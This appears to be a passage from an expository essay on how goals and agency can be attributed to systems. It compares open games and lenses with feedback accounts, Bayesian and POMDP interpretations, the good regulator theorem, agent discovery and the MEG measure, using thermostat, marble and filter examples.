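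The filter's controller passes. An award of 10 − y leads to a setting of 2, an award of 10 − 2y leads to 4, and an award of y, which rewards waste, leads to 0. The original machine, which has no filter, fails because it is a zero-player game.

The test can also show which choices the agent accepts. With two choices and the outcomes win and lose, there are only four continuations. Trying each one and recording which choices the agent accepts identifies its selection relation among the 256 possible ones. This result doesn't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an agent that always accepts losing choices might want to lose or might be bad at winning.

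In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) similarly define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They try to identify agents from data because they think modellers often assume a causal model without much justification.

The same criticism applies to the test within categorical cybernetics. Inside a model, the test can only return what the modeller put in, namely argmax for one component and a single strategy for another. To learn anything new, we have to apply the test to a real system.

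Real systems also need a way to detect the change. A lens produces its output before any feedback arrives, so the information has to come in the observation, in feedback from earlier rounds or, as in Capucci's diegetic games, in the form of a whole payoff function.

### A thermostat, a ball and a lookup table

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on below 20 degrees and off above it. The heater adds 3 degrees an hour and the room loses 1 degree an hour, so the heater runs for 8 hours a day. If someone opens a window and the loss rises to 2 degrees an hour, the heater runs for 16 hours a day. The thermostat passes the test if we treat the daily hours of heating as its choice, because that number changes when heating has a different effect on the room.

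The thermostat fails if we treat its switching rule as the thing it chooses. Suppose someone closes the window and replaces the heater with a cooler that removes 3 degrees an hour. Below 20 degrees, the thermostat keeps the cooler on, so the room loses 4 degrees an hour instead of the 1 it would lose with the cooler off. A system that chose its switching rule by the rule's effects would keep the cooler off.

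The CyberCat Institute treats a thermostat as an extreme case of a system with imposed preferences. On that view, we should count the designer as part of the system. The two together pass the test that the thermostat alone fails, because the designer would have reversed the switching rule if the thermostat controlled a cooler instead of a heater. A thermostat that tried both settings and kept whichever moved the room towards 20 degrees would pass by itself, but someone would still have had to choose that target.

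A ball rolling downhill is harder to exclude. If the height of the ground at position x is (x − 2)², friction eventually brings the ball to rest at 2, and reshaping the ground to (x − 5)² moves the resting point to 5. The ball therefore passes the test if we treat the height of the ground as the continuation. Under heavy friction its motion is essentially gradient descent, so anyone who uses this test to attribute a goal to a gradient-based learner should also attribute one to the ball.

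We could instead treat the slope as part of the process that moves the ball, and the continuation as whatever happens once the ball arrives. The ball then fails the test, because putting a cushion or a spike at the bottom doesn't change where it goes. But the learner also fails if we treat the loss as part of the training process and the continuation as what happens to the network afterwards, because training produces the same weights whether the engineer later uses the network or deletes it.

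An endgame table in chess lists the best move for every position with only a few pieces. Following it gives perfect play in these positions, but if the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game, the table would still list the same moves. The table therefore fails the test. Whoever computed it optimised its moves for the old rules.

A lookup table can pass the test if its input includes the continuation. With two choices and two outcomes, win and lose, there are four continuations, and a table with four rows can list a best choice for each. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a system deliberates. But large tables are impractical. Ten choices and ten possible outcomes would require 10¹⁰ rows, so a system that passes across a wide range of continuations probably uses a more compact procedure.

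In an open game, a player's strategy is a lookup table from observations to moves. The test is whether something would replace that table if the continuation changed, and the result depends on how much of the surroundings we count as part of the player.

### Where the agent ends

In all three cases, the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that standard theories of rational action assume such a boundary and that real agents don't have one. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. For him, the game is a function from button presses to results, and he can choose the input that gives the best result. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to affect. She is made of the same material as the rest of it, is too small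 to hold a complete model of it, and has no fixed channels for input and output.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic, and give argmax as the simplest model of one. Their objection to this model applies directly to selection relations, which need a function that gives an outcome for every alternative. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is itself a fact about the world and she makes only one.

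They illustrate the difficulty with an agent who can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. In a categorical model, the continuation gives 5 for the first choice and 10 for the second, and argmax selects the second. But suppose the agent reasons about itself as part of the world and is certain that it will take the $5. It then assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so calculating the expected payoff given that choice requires dividing by zero.

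An agent that searches for proofs about its own actions can choose the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that is choosing between $5 and $10, proves that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and so takes the $5. Its conclusion is trivially true, because it doesn't take the $10, and in logic any "if" statement is true when its first part is false. The modeller avoids these problems by writing down the payoff for the choice the agent doesn't make.

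The boundary can also affect which choice is best. Suppose two robots with the same program and the same experiences play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Should each robot treat its decision as controlling both moves or only its own? A categorical model can represent either answer. If the model has two separate maximisers, both robots defect under the payoffs used earlier. If it has a single parameter port whose value is copied to both moves, cooperating gives each robot 2 and defecting gives each 1, so the maximiser cooperates. The framework provides no reason to prefer one model to the other.

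Compositional models at least allow the boundary between a system and its surroundings to be drawn in several places, because part of the system can be treated as surroundings for the rest. In his post on contexts for the CyberCat Institute (2024), Hedges calls this "demoting" the part, and requires that demoting two parts one after the other give the same result as joining them and demoting the composite. A modeller can therefore draw the boundary around the controller, around the controller and the machine, or around one player in a larger game, and the descriptions will be consistent.

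This partly answers the embedded-agency objection. It removes the need for one privileged boundary, but every possible boundary still crosses wires in a diagram the modeller has drawn. If a system has no well-defined channels, as Demski and Garrabrant say of embedded agents, the modeller has to invent them before composing anything.

In his paper on game semantics, Hedges relaxes another of the dualistic assumptions, that a player moves before the feedback arrives. Ordinary open games make this assumption, but his "computable open games" allow moves and feedback to depend on each other. All values start out undefined, and the players' functions run repeatedly until nothing changes. In a variant of matching pennies, each player can make their move depend on the other's. With some strategies, play deadlocks because each player waits for the other to go first, so there is no outcome for a player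 to rank.

Demski and Garrabrant also worry that agents able to modify themselves might change their original goals. In open games with agency, no wire leads into a selection relation, so nothing the agent does can alter it. A modeller can make part of an objective adjustable, as with the generator's loss in a generative adversarial network, but then has to specify the update rule that adjusts it.

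## Attributing a goal to a system from what it does

In an open game with agency, the modeller attaches a goal and then works out what the players do. In other accounts, we start with a system whose dynamics or behaviour we already know, and ask when we may ascribe a goal to it.

### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has such a goal, but a clock, although designed for a purpose, does not because its movement has no final condition.

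They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the error (the gap between the present state and the goal) controls what the object does next. They say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also list purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct. The two statements are compatible only if a signal received before the strike counts as feedback.

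Negative feedback doesn't guarantee that a system reaches its goal. If each correction is too large, the system overshoots by more every time, like the learner whose learning rate was too high. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definitions would count a motionless object surrounded by moving ones as exhibiting "behavior". He also objected that a goal may not exist, or that a system may never reach it. A treasure hunter, for example, can dig for a chest that nobody buried, but he can't reach any correlation with it, and no signal from it can correct his digging. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in reply that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything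 in their paper.

The objection is strong if the goal has to be an external thing that sends signals, but weaker for a thermostat, which computes its error from a stored setting. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room that the heater can't warm past 15 will keep the heater on forever, because the error never falls below 5 degrees. But then the goal is the setting, not a condition of the room. The treasure hunter's goal must likewise depend on something in the treasure hunter, such as a belief about a chest, and the 1943 definition doesn't mention beliefs.

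### Marbles and kidneys

The feedback account also led to definitions that admit too much. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes two signs of goal-directedness that later accounts used. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal state from many starting points, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances. A mammal's kidneys and muscles meet both conditions by keeping its blood at about 90% water. A marble in a bowl also meets them, because it rolls back to the bottom wherever someone pushes it.

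The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring several independent variables to govern the system. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't help, because a steel pendulum hung over a magnet also has two. Nagel's later version requires the system's own structure to produce the balance between disturbing and restoring forces. A steam engine's governor meets this condition, since disconnecting it stops it from controlling the speed. But the marble in its bowl meets it too, since smashing the bowl stops the marble from returning to the bottom.

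Bedau rejects the alternative view that a system has a goal only if somebody takes an interest in its final state. He objects that undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody cares about, and that caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal. He thinks the whole approach fails because it leaves out values. If he is right, no description of a system's dynamics, however detailed, will distinguish the kidney from the marble.

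### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

More recent work makes the observer's interpretation explicit and tests it for consistency. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, begin with beliefs and leave goals aside. Their machine has a set of states, a set of inputs, and a rule for the next state, which may be random. An interpretation adds two things:

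- a model of some hidden variable and of how it produces the inputs;
- an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each state m a probability distribution over the hidden variable.

For a machine without randomness, let u(m, s) be the state that follows m after input s. The interpretation is consistent if

ψ(u(m, s)) = the Bayesian posterior of ψ(m) given s,

for every input s to which the belief and model give a positive probability.

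One of their examples is a machine with two possible inputs that stores only d, the number of times the first has occurred minus the number of times the second has. Suppose the inputs are a lamp being on or off, and the hidden variable is whether the lamp comes on with probability 0.8 or 0.2 each time. If ψ gives both hypotheses a probability of 0.5 at d = 0, it must give the first one 0.8 at d = 1 and about 0.94 at d = 2. An "on" followed by an "off" returns d to 0 and the belief to 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires.

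The same machine has a consistent interpretation with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, under which d = 1 stands for a belief of 0.9. It has none with 0.8 and 0.4, because an "on" and an "off" together should then reduce the odds of the first hypothesis by a third, but d returns to 0. The machine's dynamics therefore rule out some interpretations without selecting one. Virgo and colleagues accept this, though they leave open whether a designer's intention or an evolutionary history could select one.

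Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which the model contains nothing to be uncertain about. A finite machine can have other interpretations only if some of its transitions are impossible, so noise that makes every transition possible leaves only the trivial one.

The definition doesn't depend on the true source of the inputs. If someone connected the lamp to a timer, the machine would have the same interpretations, and the beliefs would be consistent but wrong.

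### Adding a goal

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends this to actions and goals. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only clues about its situation, and rewards depend on the hidden situation and the action. In the standard solution, the agent updates a belief about the situation by Bayes' rule and follows an optimal policy π*, which assigns an action to each belief.

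Suppose a machine has an output function ω, which assigns an action to each state. An observer can interpret the machine as solving a POMDP if two conditions hold:

1. ψ satisfies the Bayesian condition, with a model that includes the effects of actions.
2. ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)) for every state m.

The rewards and the hidden situations belong to the interpretation. Neither need exist in the physical world, and the machine never receives the rewards. The interpretation can therefore cover Taylor's treasure hunter, whose digging can be optimal for a POMDP that contains a chest even if no chest is buried where he digs.

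Biehl and Virgo's worked example shows how little can be learned about the reward from the machine alone. The example comes from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik and has two hidden situations and two actions. The machine's state m is the probability of situation 1. When m = 1, the machine takes action 2, which has a reward of 0. Action 1 has a reward of 4, and its later disadvantages are too small to make it the worse choice. The machine is therefore not optimal if the numbers are rewards, as the example labels them, but it is optimal if they are costs, which Sondik's paper was about. The Bayesian condition holds in both cases because it doesn't involve rewards.

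A system can satisfy both conditions for several goals at once. Some of these goals differ only in scale, such as when all the rewards are doubled, but others differ in substance. Suppose a controller remembers the latest lamp reading, clears the machine after "on" and runs it after "off". Under one interpretation, the lamp lights exactly when the machine is clogged, and the rewards favour clearing clogged machines and running clear ones. Under another, the lamp lights exactly when the machine is clear, and the rewards favour clearing clear machines and running clogged ones. Both interpretations satisfy the two conditions if their models treat the machine's state each day as a fresh coin toss.

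Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations pair different rewards with different planners. Biehl and Virgo fix the planner as optimal, but the observer can still adjust the beliefs to suit the reward. We could reject the second interpretation by checking when the lamp lights. Requiring every model to match the world, though, would also rule out mistaken agents, including the treasure hunter.

Biehl and Virgo were inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A successor, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets a system's external behaviour without reference to its internal state. Two machines that behave identically must then have the same interpretations, even if one stores a running count and the other uses a lookup table.

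### A good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper is titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, but its theorem proves this only for regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for all good regulators by changing the definition of having a model. Capucci, who built the diegetic open games, co-wrote the 2025 paper.

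Their agent has a set of states X. In state x it takes the action r(x), and after a sensor reading s it moves to state u(x, s). The environment has a set of states Y, and responds to an action with a new state and a reading. Nothing is random. An observer chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y), which are the acceptable combinations of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set R of pairs, called a regulating set, that meets three conditions:

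- R is not empty;
- R lies inside G;
- the agent and environment never leave R once they are in it.

In a simple example, a thermostat is either on or off, and the room temperature is a whole number of degrees. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is on and cools by one if it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" below 20 degrees and "warm" otherwise, and the thermostat switches on after "cold" and off after "warm". The system moves from (off, 20) to (on, 19) and then back to (off, 20). If the good set consists of all pairs with a temperature from 19 to 25, these two pairs form a regulating set.

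The theorem turns R and G into beliefs and goals. The belief map ψ sends x to the set of environment states y for which (x, y) is in R, and the normative map φ does the same with G. Neither map assigns probabilities to these states. After each action and reading, the new belief must include every environment state compatible with the old belief. It may include more, because the agent is allowed to forget.

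By the theorem, the agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set R, exactly when ψ updates consistently, at least one belief is non-empty, and ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, meaning that the agent always believes its goal is satisfied. For the thermostat with the small regulating set, "off" stands for the belief that the room is at 20 degrees and "on" for the belief that it is at 19. The largest regulating set inside the same G pairs "off" with 20 to 25 degrees and "on" with 19 to 24, so the beliefs attributed to the thermostat are vaguer.

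The attributed model can be trivial. A doorstop has a single state, so the theorem can attribute only one unchanging belief to it. The room and the set R may both be complicated, but neither varies with the doorstop's state. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as he eliminates suspects. They don't offer a way to remove the trivial parts of a model, and they don't conclude that designers must start by building a model.

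The observer supplies the regulation goal, as the paper says, though the thermostat's dynamics partly restrict the choice. From any starting point, the system ends up alternating between (off, 20) and (on, 19), so the thermostat is a good regulator for exactly the good sets that contain both pairs. Its goal could be to stay between 19 and 25 degrees, between 0 and 20, or at any temperature at all, but it couldn't be to stay below 10. A marble at rest in a bowl is likewise a good regulator for any good set that contains its resting position, so the theorem doesn't solve Bedau's problem.

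Virgo and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the observer's role, such as scoring the possible choices or studying all of them together. Another way is to define the good set as the states in which the system still exists. This definition suits organisms better than thermostats, since a thermostat survives just as well at 15 degrees as at 20. It answers Bedau only if survival is the right value to build in.

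### Responding to different effects

The accounts so far use one arrangement of system and surroundings. Kenton and colleagues use experiments that change the arrangement, which lets them identify a system as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. They work with causal models, where each variable has a mechanism, a rule for how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision D is its policy π. Let M be the mechanism of another variable V. The decision responds to V if, for some pair of mechanisms m and m',

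π when we set M = m ≠ π when we set M = m',

with all the other mechanisms held fixed.

An agent responds to changes in its means as well as its goal, so a response alone doesn't identify the goal. The criterion is therefore whether the response remains when we stop V from affecting any other variable. If the response remains, D is a decision and V is something the agent values for its own sake.

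The filter's controller chooses the setting p that maximises the inspector's award minus p²/4. When the filter leaves 6 − p litres, the controller chooses 2. With a weaker filter that leaves 6 − p/2 litres, the controller chooses 1, so the setting responds to the mechanism for litres. If the inspector instead awards 5 points however many litres are left, the controller chooses 0 with either filter, so the litres were only a means. The setting also responds to the rule for the controller's score. Since the score affects nothing else in the model, this response remains, which makes the score the goal.

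Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms. The first builds a graph of these responses from experimental data, the second uses that graph to mark the decisions and utilities, and the third converts a marked graph back into a graph of responses. They prove all three correct under their assumptions.

This approach doesn't need a candidate utility function, but the modeller must list the right variables. If the score were missing from the list, litres would affect no other variable, and the criterion would mark litres as the goal. As with varying the continuation, the agent's response also doesn't show whether it wants a high score or a low one.

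### Predicting behaviour from a utility function

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) measures how well a candidate utility function predicts a system's behaviour. A utility function alone doesn't determine a prediction, because a system might pursue it more or less successfully. For each attainable expected utility, the paper therefore uses the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these are the softmax policies from the stag hunt, the corresponding policies that favour low utilities, and the limits of both.

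For a single choice among n actions, the maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of an observed policy π with respect to a utility function U is

MEG = max E[log π'(a) − log(1/n)].

The maximum runs over the maximum-entropy policies π' for U, and the average runs over actions a drawn from π. The result is how much better the best π' predicts those actions than a uniform guess does.

Suppose the filter has only the settings 0, 2 and 6, and the controller always chooses 2. We can test two candidates:

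| Candidate utility | Setting 0 | Setting 2 | Setting 6 | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award minus penalty | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Award alone | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0.04 |

Setting 2 is the best choice under the first candidate, so a maximum-entropy policy can predict it with certainty, and MEG is log 3, or about 1.10. Under the second candidate, setting 2 ranks between the other two, so no maximum-entropy policy gives it a probability above about 0.35, barely more than the 1/3 of a uniform guess.

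The measure handles one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations well. A utility function that is always 0 predicts only uniform behaviour, so no policy scores above 0 on it. But the measure does not exclude other rivals, such as a utility of 1 for setting 2 and 0 for the others, which also scores 1.10. The negative of the first candidate scores the same, because the attainable utilities include the lowest one, and a system that always does as badly as possible is as predictable as one that always does as well as possible.

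*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports conceptual and technical problems with this definition, and difficulties with probing a system's internal states for goals instead. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

Given a list of actions, a candidate utility and a policy, everyone who computes MEG gets the same number, but that number depends on which actions are listed. Adding a setting of 4, which the controller never uses and which is worth 4 under the first candidate, raises the score from log 3 to log 4, or about 1.39, although the controller's behaviour is the same. Similarly, whether a consistent interpretation exists is a fact about a machine, even if nobody ever looks for one. This answers Bedau's point about undiscovered organisms,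 but not his point about the marble, because the same is true of marbles.

### Expressing these accounts with lenses

Most of these accounts need someone to propose a goal before the test can begin. Each one would also put the goal in a different place in a model built from lenses:

| Account | Goal needed as input | Where the goal would go |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | A final condition | A costate that returns the error |
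| Solving a POMDP | A reward function | A costate on beliefs |
| Good regulation | A good set | A relation between agent and environment states |
| Response to different effects | None, but the variables must include it | The costate that the experimenter varies |
| MEG | A utility function | A costate carried back to the decision |

The CyberCat Institute's general form for iteration can already express negative feedback. The costate can return the current temperature and the error, and the iterator can add a multiple of the error to the temperature.

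The agent in the good regulator theorem is a lens, although the paper doesn't describe it as one. Its forward map r sends a state in X to an action in A, and its backward map u takes a state and a reading in S and returns a state, so the agent is a lens from (X, X) to (A, S). An environment in a fixed state assigns a reading to each action, so it is a costate on (A, S). With the room at 20 degrees, this costate returns "warm" for heating and "cold" for not heating. Composing the thermostat with this costate gives a function that sends "off" to "on" and "on" to "off", which is how the thermostat's state changes in the next minute.

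This costate returns readings and contains no scores, so the goal has to be specified separately, by the good set. A good set pairs agent states with environment states, and each environment state supplies a costate. It therefore has almost the same form as a selection relation, which pairs states with costates. Unlike a selection relation, a good set can accept one environment state and reject another that gives the same readings now but different ones later.

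Virgo and colleagues (2021) say their interpretation maps seem simpler than lenses because the maps lack the two-way structure. They conjecture that Bayesian smoothing, which revises beliefs about the past in the light of later evidence, would need something closer to lenses. They leave the relationship between interpretation maps and lenses to future work.

Part of the connection is easy to make for Biehl and Virgo. Their ideal solver, whose states are beliefs, is a lens of the same kind as the thermostat, with π* as its forward map and Bayesian updating as its backward map. If the interpreted machine is deterministic, their two conditions require ψ to translate its lens into the solver's. The machine's action must match the solver's, and ψ must send its next state to the solver's next belief, except after inputs that are impossible under the model. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's Bellman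 optics could compute the solver's value function, with beliefs in place of situations, but argmax would still be a separate step.

In an open game, the criterion of Kenton and colleagues would become the earlier test of varying the continuation, plus a step that makes the continuation constant to separate means from ends. MEG would need a selection relation on random strategies that accepts exactly the maximum-entropy policies for the carried-back payoff function. It would then use predictive accuracy to measure how far a strategy is from an accepted one, whereas Ghani's tolerance measures differences in payoffs. Both groups developed their criteria for causal models and did not translate them into lenses.
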